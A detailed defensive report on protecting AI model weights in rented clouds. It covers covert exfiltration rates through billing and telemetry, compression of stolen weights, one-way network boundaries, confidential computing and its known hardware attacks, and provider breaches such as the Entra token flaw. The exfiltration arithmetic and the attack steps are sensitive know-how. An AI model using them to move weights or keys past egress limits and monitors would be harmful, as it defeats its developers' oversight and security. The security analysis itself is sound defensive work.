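The shortest time needed to leak a file is its size divided by the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which the channel can carry information reliably. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a control from NIST's catalog of security measures that calls for organizations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. It also states that developers are in the best position to find these channels. In a cloud, the provider develops the management system. NIST's low, moderate and high baselines all omit the control, so a provider can meet any of them without estimating this bandwidth.

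The example below uses one terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a cluster of 10,000 servers. Providers do not say how large their usage records or telemetry replies are, so the inputs are illustrative. The calculation assumes the thief controls every bit of every record on every server and that no errors occur, so the rates are upper bounds for those inputs.

Suppose each server produces one 64-bit billing record an hour. The cluster then sends out 640,000 bits an hour, or about 178 bits a second, and at that rate the terabyte would take about 1,400 years to send. If each server also reports 100 measurements a minute, at 64 bits each, the rate rises to about 1.07 million bits a second and the time falls to about 87 days. Detailed monitoring could therefore be fast enough for a thief who is willing to wait a few months.

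A real program would have less control over the numbers. A billing record that shows only how many seconds a server ran in the past hour has about 3,600 possible values and carries just under 12 bits, so the theft would take about 7,700 years. If the program can set each measurement to only 100 distinguishable levels, a measurement carries fewer than seven bits, and the 87-day estimate rises to a little over two years.

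The tenant can also reduce the number of reports. If a program inside the boundary combined the measurements of all 10,000 servers into one set of 100 averages a minute, the rate would fall to about 107 bits a second and the theft would take about 2,400 years. But the provider could no longer tell from those averages which server had a failing fan, so it would need a separate fault report, perhaps limited to a few fixed codes a day for each machine.

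Some of the other exits have documented limits, and these exits are more worrying than the bill. Google's limits on guest attributes allow ten values of up to 256 kibibytes each a minute. At that rate, one machine could send out about 350,000 bits a second, or a terabyte in about 265 days, and 10,000 machines could send out a terabyte in less than 40 minutes. Amazon allows a network interface 1,024 name-lookup packets a second. If each carried 100 bytes of stolen data (another illustrative figure), the interface could leak a terabyte in about 113 days. A tenant can turn off both exits, and should do so before worrying about the bill.

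### Compression shortens the wait

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Developers often compress models to make them run faster, but the compressed version has to work well immediately. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress much harder and repair the damage later with some extra training. Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short table. It then does the same to the remaining error, up to four times. The thief sends out the table and the list of matches, rebuilds an approximate model elsewhere and trains it further.

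The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens (pieces of text), roughly 0.01% of the number used to train the original. It then scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

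The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may account for part of the loss. The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression has less support. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold and found that the rebuilt weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not run a full evaluation. In their tests, larger models seemed easier to compress, and leading models are much larger than any of these. A careful defender should plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as possible.

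The table applies both ratios to the examples above.

| Route out | Bits a second | One terabyte | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing records, 10,000 servers | 178 | 1,400 years | 89 years | 14 years |
| 100 measurements a minute from each of 10,000 servers | 1.07 million | 87 days | 5.4 days | 21 hours |
| 100 averages a minute for the whole cluster | 107 | 2,400 years | 150 years | 24 years |
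| Guest attributes, one Google machine | 350,000 | 265 days | 17 days | 2.6 days |
| Name lookups, one Amazon interface | 819,000 | 113 days | 7 days | 27 hours |

Brown and colleagues calculate their compression ratios relative to weights stored at 16 bits. If the terabyte is a trillion weights that the developer has already rounded to eight bits each, 16-fold compression by their measure shrinks it only eightfold, which reduces the 87 days to 11.

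A slow theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues modeled a thief who hides weights in the answers that a chatbot sends to 200,000 fake accounts. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, ten pages of text per account each day, a tenth of the text available for hidden data, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With those inputs, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days and succeeds about one time in 400. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days and succeeds about 83% of the time. The constant chance of detection is a simplification, since a thief who sends more data is presumably easier to spot. Extra training to make the weights harder to compress helped little. It made compression 3 to 10% harder.

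Compression also affects where a defender should set an egress limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic argument for such limits, that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But a one-terabyte model compressed 100-fold would fit within that limit. A tenant should therefore compare the limit with the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights, and count all the data that leaves over the model's lifetime.

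The defender can use compression too, since smaller answers allow a lower cap on outgoing data without cutting customers off. The text that models produce shrinks more easily than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat logs to about 9% of their original size by giving a language model a small add-on trained for each subject, compared with 18% without the add-ons.

They also tried a more extreme arrangement, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the large model. On most of their tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered the questions itself, so the large model's ten bits often added little.

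### A key is small enough to fit in the bill

These times apply only if the thief needs a large file. A modern encryption key has 256 bits, which fit in four 64-bit billing records. One server could leak the key in four hours, or four servers could leak it in one hour. If each record held only a 12-bit running time, 22 servers could still leak the key within an hour.

Developers keep encrypted copies of weights in backups and on network disks, and these copies may be outside the boundary. A cap on the cluster's traffic doesn't protect copies stored outside the cluster, and someone who has copied one needs only the key to read it. Suppose a provider employee can copy the encrypted backup and read the usage records, and a malicious program inside the cluster can read the key. The program then needs to leak only the 256-bit key through the usage records, about 30 billion times less data than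 the weights.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explained why capacity, the rate at which a channel can carry very long messages, is the wrong measure here. They constructed a channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. They proposed a "small message criterion" that also considers how long the secret is and how accurately it arrives. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only if information keeps escaping fast enough.

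A tenant relying on an egress limit therefore also has to keep encrypted copies inside the boundary, or keep the keys in protected hardware that ordinary programs cannot read. Changing the key later does not stop a thief who has already copied the encrypted file, because the old key still decrypts that copy.

### Diodes made of software

A tenant with no place to install a physical diode can try to build a one-way boundary from what the cloud offers. The simplest version uses routing and firewall rules that admit traffic to the cluster and drop everything coming out. A more elaborate version puts a guard on a rented machine between the cluster and the outside network.

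Such a diode can work against an intruder who controls a program in the cluster but has no permission to change the rules. To build one, the tenant needs a filter that drops replies as well as new connections, and transfer software that works without acknowledgements. The tenant also has to close the outbound paths that firewalls don't filter. Permission to change the rules should belong to a separate account that needs two people's approval.

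Anyone who controls a layer beneath a software limit can get around it. A guard program relies on its operating system, which relies on the hypervisor, if there is one, and then on the machine's firmware. An intruder in the control plane could change the firewall rules, and a provider insider able to load altered firmware could send packets out without changing those rules. The tenant's settings might look the same afterwards. Proposals for SL5, the highest of the security levels suggested for AI developers, put a rate limit in hardware.

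The best case for a software diode is in *vCDS*, a paper by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues at the US Air Force and two universities, cleared for release in 2021. It describes a cross-domain solution that could run in a cloud instead of a guarded room. The system is built on seL4, a very small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved that its code matches its specification. The high side and the low side each run in a virtual machine on top of seL4, and data passes between them through shared memory that the designers configured to be one-way. They fixed all permitted connections before compiling the system, so a program cannot create a new one while the system is running.

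The prototype is also reasonably fast. It moved about 327 million bytes a second from the low side to the high side, 19% less than an ordinary Linux program using shared memory. At that speed, a terabyte takes about 51 minutes. An intruder confined to the high-side virtual machine would have to defeat a proved core or find a mistake elsewhere, which is much harder than editing a firewall rule.

Daughety and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their proof. It did not cover timing, so a covert timing channel could remain. It assumed that the hardware behaves as expected, and nobody had a way to verify that the configuration of the components, which includes the one-way connection, was correct. To protect the high side from the machine's owner, the design adds AMD's memory encryption, which had known weaknesses. The proved version lacked this encryption, so it was not safe to run on someone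 else's machine, and the designers had not formally verified the version with encryption. They left testing in a real cloud to future work.

Renting the machine makes the assumption about hardware harder to accept. On a virtual server, the provider's hypervisor would run beneath seL4 and provide the hardware behavior that the proof assumes. On a bare metal server, seL4 could run directly on the main processor, but network traffic would still pass through cards whose firmware the provider writes and can replace. The prototype's high side also has its own network connection for remote management. A tenant who copied the design would have to close or filter that connection, because data leaving through it would bypass the diode.

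## Tests and proofs: can encryption and attestation shut the provider out

A tenant that cannot close the provider's connections can try to make what passes through them unreadable. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or a network. But a processor has to decrypt data before computing with it, and whoever controls the machine could then copy the data. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's operator. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running, which the tenant can check remotely.

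*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for running a finished model under this protection. It involves three parties who do not trust one another. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner, who sends the model questions, wants to keep the questions and answers secret. The service provider wants to host the system and assure the other two that it cannot read their data. In a rented cluster, the tenant is the model owner and the cloud company is the service provider. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the host machine, the network and the storage.

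### How the weights reach the chip

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA's two recent generations of accelerators fit into such a system. Together, the two documents give this sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and uploads them to the provider's ordinary storage. It also encrypts the data key, using a second key that stays in a key service.
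2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine on the rented server. During this measured boot, the hardware records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it loads.
3. The accelerator starts, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Its firmware and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a session key that the host does not learn.
4. The processor signs a report containing the virtual machine's fingerprints. The accelerator signs its own report with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. A verification service compares both reports with known-good values.
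5. The virtual machine sends its report to the key service, along with a newly made public key. If the report is correct, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with that public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. It encrypts them again with the session key and passes them to the accelerator through a shared area of memory, where the host sees only encrypted data.
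7. The accelerator decrypts the weights into its own memory and starts work. If the model is spread over several accelerators, they exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this link, but Hopper does not.

If the tenant controls the key service, the provider never holds both the encrypted weights and the key. But the most convenient key service is the provider's own, which can often check attestation reports automatically. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the policies on such a service and decrypt the weights. An intruder who had taken over the tenant's administrator account could also get permission to decrypt the stored copy with one edit to the key policy, without attacking the protected machine.

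The tenant can run its own key service elsewhere, but it must then protect the connection, store the keys safely and check attestation reports correctly, all of which are hard. It can instead run the key service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves that environment. Current proposals for protecting the most dangerous models effectively require this. It's awkward to build because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights, which would leave a thief with stolen credentials little time to use them.

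Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. The program that loads the model must decrypt the weights, so a bug or hidden function in it could send them out after every check had passed. The remedy is to let all parties audit the source code and to make the build reproducible, so that each can compile the program and compare the result with the version in use. The tenant must also remove retired versions from the key policy. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, and the key service would still release the key to it.

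The protection is also weaker inside the accelerator than in the processor's memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls which programs may read the accelerator's memory but does not encrypt it, because the chip reads the weights constantly and encryption would slow every read. Someone who could probe that memory directly or bypass the firmware could therefore read the weights.

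### Amazon's evidence for its own barrier

Amazon uses the term confidential computing for the restrictions that its Nitro servers place on its own staff. It describes these restrictions as always on and as covering the data a customer sends to an accelerator. Because Amazon builds this barrier itself, a tenant using it has to trust the company it wants to shut out, instead of trusting Intel, AMD or NVIDIA as it would with the chipmakers' features.

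Outside evidence for Amazon's barrier comes mainly from a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy, which AWS commissioned in late 2022 and which continued into early 2023. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French version of the report, examines seven claims about the commands Amazon's staff use to manage its servers. Four repeat what AWS's whitepaper says about logins, maintenance commands, identity checks and logging. The other three are that employees cannot read customer content on a server's local storage or on encrypted network disks, that they cannot read encrypted network traffic, and that hosts run only tested, signed software and employees cannot put code on them directly.

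The consultants concluded that the design supported all seven claims. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes NCC as having "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" them. The consultants also described limits on what a dishonest operator could do. An operator's access token expires quickly and works only for particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines the operator can affect in a given period. Misuse would therefore do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

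NCC interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents. It did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation in depth. It excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, physical security, and any general assessment of the EC2 control services. Redford and Kuan state that NCC cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that the system Amazon built matches the design. The review is good evidence that Amazon designed the system to keep its own staff out. But NCC gives no assurance about later changes in policy, whether Amazon chooses them or someone forces them on it, so the review is weak evidence about what a state could make the provider do.

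Amazon has since gone much further on one component. The Nitro Isolation Engine, which it released in 2026, is a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of customers' virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon has proved four properties of this code:

- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
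- Functional correctness: each verified command to the engine does exactly what its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never reaches a state that would make it fail while running.
- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

A computer checked the proofs, which had grown to 330,000 lines by the time of Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026). They hold for every possible sequence of the events they cover, which testing could not establish. So far they cover the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a working program, both work correctly. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, and they could then judge whether the specification captures everything a customer needs. A tenant would still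 want evidence that its own server runs the proved code.

This is an advance on the 2023 review, which did not assess the hypervisor. But the proof covers only a small part of the system an AI developer depends on. It leaves out the firmware of the Nitro Cards, which carry all network and storage traffic. It does not help a tenant on a bare metal server, which has no hypervisor. The only servers Saidi lists as running the proved hypervisor use Graviton5, a processor designed by Amazon. NVIDIA's 2025 paper names only Intel and AMD processors as hosts for the confidential mode of its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so a tenant using those chips could not combine the proved hypervisor with NVIDIA's protection.

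The confidentiality property resembles Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, but applies between virtual machines. It stops one customer's machine from reading another's memory. The proof would still hold if a program allowed to use the network sent the weights out through the network card.

### Attacks that need hands on the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that involve attaching a small device to a server's memory. The most serious for AI developers is TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the current type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) built the equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove its identity, even though Intel's own system rated the machine as fully up to date.

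With that key, an attacker can sign a false attestation report. Chuang and colleagues ran unprotected programs while passing Intel's checks, and presented an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer as their own. In the sequence above, the key service would accept the false report and send the data key to an unprotected machine. The attacker would not need to touch the tenant's servers, because the extracted key could come from any vulnerable machine that the key service accepts.

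The attacker also has to control the host's operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A cloud company as a whole has both kinds of access, but a single technician may have only one, particularly at a provider that stops its staff from logging in to hosts. A provider's internal controls can therefore still make this theft harder.

Battering RAM is even cheaper, with hardware that costs under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed it. The attack works on servers with the older DDR4 memory, and The Hacker News (2025) lists Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP protections as affected. WireTap, the third attack, also targets SGX on DDR4 machines.

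The chipmakers do not treat these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, but places physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

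Processor makers could not easily fix the problem. The processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, which creates patterns an observer can exploit. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers avoided this but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption hardware in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending against such attacks, therefore treats waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic for now.

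NVIDIA's position is less clear. In August 2025, two months before Intel and AMD published their notices on TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threat model but included basic ones. TEE.fail is hard to call sophisticated, since it costs under $1,000 and needs little more than tweezers and a soldering iron. Nertney and Mandakolathur also stated the goal of stopping devices attached to memory, or to the connection between processor and accelerator, from leaking data. NVIDIA cannot meet that goal alone, because its chips rely on the Intel or AMD processor to protect the virtual machine's memory.

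Some users have responded by checking where a machine is. A key service can accept only processors on a list of machines known to be in a secure building, which would defeat a false report signed with a key from someone else's server. An AI developer should do this, since it knows which machines it rents. But the check relies on the provider to keep the building secure. Chuang and colleagues state on their poster that users "must ensure they trust their cloud," so a tenant that turned to encryption because it did not trust its cloud still has to trust it.

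### Attacks through software

Some attacks need control of the host but no added hardware. A provider has this control, and an intruder who had taken over its management systems might too. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) describes an attack that uses timing to recover data from some programs protected by Intel's TDX, which NVIDIA's confidential mode uses on Intel servers. The attacker must fully control the host and modify its hypervisor. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, concluded that its own products were safe because it trusts its cloud providers not to do this.

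*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a deeper break in AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Using software alone, the researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the root secret used to derive its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could sign false attestation reports that appear to come from the processor. A tenant can reduce the risk by refusing to release keys to Milan machines. An ordinary customer in a virtual machine probably could not carry out this attack, since it targets a part of the processor below the hypervisor.

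Other tenants have fewer ways to attack. Many past attacks relied on two customers sharing a processor's cache, its fast internal memory. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that AWS customers never share the two cache levels closest to the core, or threads on the same core. A tenant that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers.

The shared networks around the server are more exposed. Jain and colleagues describe attacks from another host on the same management network and from another customer's accelerator on the same fast chip-to-chip network. They cite earlier work in which a host outside the victim's job copied accelerator memory at high speed without interrupting the job. Their defense shuffles the weights in memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents cannot easily reassemble the model. They say this makes theft harder but does not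 guarantee secrecy, and it fails if the attacker controls the hypervisor.

Accelerator memory has also proved vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory in patterns that corrupt nearby data. OSG (2026), a US research-computing consortium, warned in August about GPUThor, a version that overwhelms the error correction that had stopped earlier attempts. Researchers showed that it could disable an accelerator or give the attacker root-level control. NVIDIA responded with guidance for its customers. Because NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns each accelerator to a single virtual machine, another customer would have no direct way to run the attack on the tenant's chip, but a malicious program in the tenant's own job might be able to.

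| Attack | Access needed | Added equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the host's operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA attestation that depends on them |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| T-time | Full control of the host | None | Intel TDX |
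| Milan root secret | Software on the host | None | AMD EPYC Milan |
| GPUThor | A program running on the accelerator | None | NVIDIA accelerator memory |

Outsiders have examined NVIDIA's protections less thoroughly than Intel's and AMD's, partly because they can see less. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only a driver component of the system is open source. The researchers had to infer how some other parts work. They found weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA. Few attacks on the accelerator itself have been published, perhaps because it is hard to study.

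### What the protection costs

Early measurements suggested that training under this protection was impractical. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), training on four accelerators took between 3.29 and 42.36 times as long with protection as without it, with the largest slowdown for a language model. Most of the delay came from encrypting data sent between accelerators, and this work tripled when the number of accelerators rose from two to four.

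Blackwell GPUs have made confidential computing more practical within a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with protection on and off, on a server with eight B200 accelerators. With protection on, answering questions with a well-configured model was about 1 to 3% slower, and training was 10 to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also report that standard software can lose 30 to 40% of its performance.

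The large slowdowns come mostly from how software sends commands. On one accelerator, protection raised the time for each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.41 times as long with protection. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one unit, the ratio fell to 1.04. Protection also slows training because the accelerators must constantly exchange encrypted data, and this method does not remove that slowdown.

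NVIDIA reports similar results for answering questions. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its detailed results on the newer B300 show losses of 1 to 7.5%, depending on the workload. A loss of a few percent is probably acceptable to a company protecting its main asset. Training is more expensive to protect. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. If it used all of that capacity to train under protection, a loss of 10 to 13% would be worth roughly $125 million to $163 million a month.

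That estimate assumes the slowdown stays the same at scale, which these tests do not show. A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, but Asad and Grunseid measured only one server. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they consider structurally harder to handle under protection. On the B200 and B300, NVIDIA's encrypted links connect at most eight accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a full rack at close to normal speed. A large cluster has many racks, and data moving between them also needs protection.

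Protected training is harder to run as well. NVIDIA turns off the accelerator's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing, so engineers lose a tool for diagnosing slow jobs. Training programs also save copies of the weights at intervals, and each copy has to be encrypted before it leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to finished models. If a developer trains outside a trusted execution environment and uses one only to serve customers, the weights will already have been readable on rented machines for months.

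### What the provider still controls

Even if every part of this protection works, the provider can switch the machine off. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA does not defend against a malicious hypervisor that cuts a customer's network access or the accelerator's power. The accelerator's encryption keys disappear when it resets, so the weights stay secret, but the work stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that operators who cannot reach a customer's data may still be able to use the control plane to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the services that hold it.

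Management traffic also continues, though the provider learns less from it. On Hopper and Blackwell chips in confidential mode, the baseboard management controller can no longer reach tenant data and receives only basic information about the card's health, which closes a direct route to the weights through out-of-band management. Slow leaks through telemetry and billing remain possible, because encryption does not hide how much electricity a server draws or how much data it sends.

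Attestation gives the tenant some control over updates. If the provider changes software that the report covers, the fingerprint changes and the key service can withhold the key. However, NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check at startup. To guard against changes during a run that lasts months, a tenant would have to repeat the check and be willing to stop the job if a check failed.

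In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program can reach the outside world only through a fixed channel to the host, and the provider's software carries the data from there. If the answers leave encrypted, neither the provider nor a guard on the network can tell an answer from a piece of the weights, though both can still count the bytes. A cap on egress volume therefore works with encryption, but any inspection of the contents has to happen inside the protected environment, before encryption.

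Encryption keeps the weights from a dishonest administrator at the provider, as long as the tenant's program is sound and nobody attacks the hardware. An egress limit enforced by the provider slows down a malicious program in the tenant's cluster, as long as the provider is honest. A thief with both a program inside the protected environment and a partner at the provider can defeat both defenses together, because the program can read the weights and the partner can let them past the egress limit.

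## Incidents: when provider control planes were breached, misused or failed

Chuang and colleagues attacked protected hardware in a laboratory. The intruders who have broken into Microsoft's cloud since 2023 used simpler methods, such as forged logins and bugs in management services.

### Forged logins

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user to other services. Anyone who can make tokens that those services accept can pose as any user. In 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558 made such tokens and used them to read the email of senior US officials. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) attributes the attack to the Chinese government.

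According to btw.media, the group signed its tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks let those tokens open organizations' mailboxes. The State Department spotted the intrusion in enhanced logs of mailbox access. A customer with good logs could therefore detect the theft, but only Microsoft could fix the services that accepted the tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

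In July 2025 a security researcher found a flaw that would have given an attacker similar powers without a stolen key. The finder, dirkjanm, in *One Token to rule them all*, wrote that it could have compromised nearly every customer of Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft's services use special tokens among themselves to act on a user's behalf, and an old interface called Azure AD Graph failed to check which customer such a token came from. The attack would have gone like this:

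1. The attacker requests one of these tokens as an ordinary Entra customer.
2. The attacker looks up the victim organization's identifier, which is public, and guesses the internal number of any one of its users. Microsoft assigns these numbers in rising order, so guessing takes minutes to hours.
3. The attacker puts the token inside an unsigned message that names this user. The old interface accepts the message and returns a list of the organization's most powerful administrators.
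4. The attacker names one of those administrators in a new message, and can then change anything that the administrator could.

Reading the victim's directory this way left no trace in the victim's logs. Changing it usually left an odd entry that combined the administrator's address with the name of Microsoft's Exchange service, but defenders could search for such entries only after learning what to look for. No security setting would have blocked the tokens, and nobody could revoke one during the 24 hours it lasted.

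MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning the flaw was in software only Microsoft runs, so customers had nothing to patch. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after it was reported and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers could not check this because they had no logs of the reads. The researcher tested the steps only on accounts he was allowed to use, so the claim about nearly every customer is an inference, though a well-supported one. He thought Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably safe from an attacker in the public cloud because they sign tokens with their own keys.

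### Stored copies and running servers

Storm-0558 needed only a valid-looking token because an email service has to read a customer's mail to display it. Such a token could likewise expose any data that a provider's service will decrypt for an authorized user. This does not extend to the memory of a running server. No ordinary cloud service returns the contents of an accelerator's memory to whoever presents the right token, so an identity failure does not directly expose weights held there.

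A flaw in a provider's identity system can expose model weights indirectly. The Entra flaw would have let an attacker pose as an administrator, and dirkjanm points out that such an administrator can grant themselves rights over everything the organization keeps in Azure. The attacker could then look for saved copies of the weights in ordinary storage and request them from the storage service. Encrypting the copies would have helped only if the developer kept the key outside Microsoft's key service.

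The attacker could also have used Azure's VM agent to run a script on the running machine, unless the developer had removed the agent. Encrypted memory would not have helped, since the script would have run inside the protected environment.

Only a physical one-way boundary would have stopped that script from sending the weights out, because the false administrator could have rewritten firewall rules. Even a diode would not have protected the copies stored outside it.

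### Management services that leaked in 2026

Microsoft disclosed two more breaches in November 2026. One involved Azure API Management, a service that companies use to control which requests reach their programs. To do this, it stores passwords, keys and tokens for those programs. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026), Microsoft found on November 18 that outsiders could reach some management functions in the service's older "classic" versions, and it blocked that access the next day.

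Microsoft wrote in a non-public advisory that an unauthorized party "could have used the issue" to read stored secrets. Zorz (2026), in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*, reported that attackers had stolen credentials. Norway's National Security Authority said an unknown actor had been looking for tokens and secrets in the service, and that the flaw had affected several Norwegian businesses, including the energy company Equinor. The authority had seen no evidence of harm to their operations and did not know how widely attackers had used the flaw.

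Customers had more control here than in the Entra case. Microsoft said the flaw exposed only those who had not followed its documented security advice. But customers had trouble finding out whether anyone had stolen from them. Troy Hunt, who founded the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned and uses the affected Azure service, called Microsoft's notice "infuriatingly vague", according to iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?* Microsoft told customers how to replace their secrets but did not disclose how many customers were affected.

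An AI developer's cap on outgoing traffic from its cluster would not detect the theft of these secrets, because the thief takes them from a service outside the cluster. If a stolen credential lets its holder download a stored copy of the weights or change the cap, the thief can do so with a login that looks normal. Replacing the credential prevents this only if the developer does it before the thief uses it.

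The other breach involved Entra Connect Health, a monitoring service that collects data about the identity systems customers run on their own premises and shows it to their administrators in the cloud. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced a flaw in the service on July 23, found it on November 9 and fixed it on November 19. Intruders used the flaw to read customers' names, identifiers, regions and administrators' email addresses.

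The service did not hold model weights, so none could have leaked this way. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, warned of phishing, in which criminals send administrators deceptive messages to get their passwords. But the case also shows that telemetry can be exposed after it leaves the customer. Even a tenant that carefully filters its outgoing health reports has to consider who else might read them at the provider. If a program were signaling through those reports, a flaw like this one, which stayed open for nearly four months, could let an outsider receive the signals.

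In September Microsoft fixed a similar flaw in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, that let an attacker gain higher privileges over the network. The flaw also scored 10 for severity, but nobody had observed an attack that used it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026).

### Intruders in an Air Force control plane

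The closest public case to an outsider taking over a control plane is the breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which came to light on November 27, 2026. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs scores of applications, including one that collates air defense radar data from across North America. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites one anonymous source who said that the hackers had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote.

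The report does not make clear whose control plane this was. A platform built on four providers' clouds needs its own management software, run by the Air Force or its contractor, and an intruder could take over that software without touching the providers' internal systems. If that happened, the case resembles a break-in at a tenant more than a break-in at a hyperscaler. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken any data.

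Staff found the intrusion while they were upgrading the system. This is discouraging for an AI developer, because Cloud One is one of the US military's largest platforms and its leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against attacks in 2023. In response, the Air Force paused the transfer of office applications to the platform, and its staff could not update the applications already there, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities.

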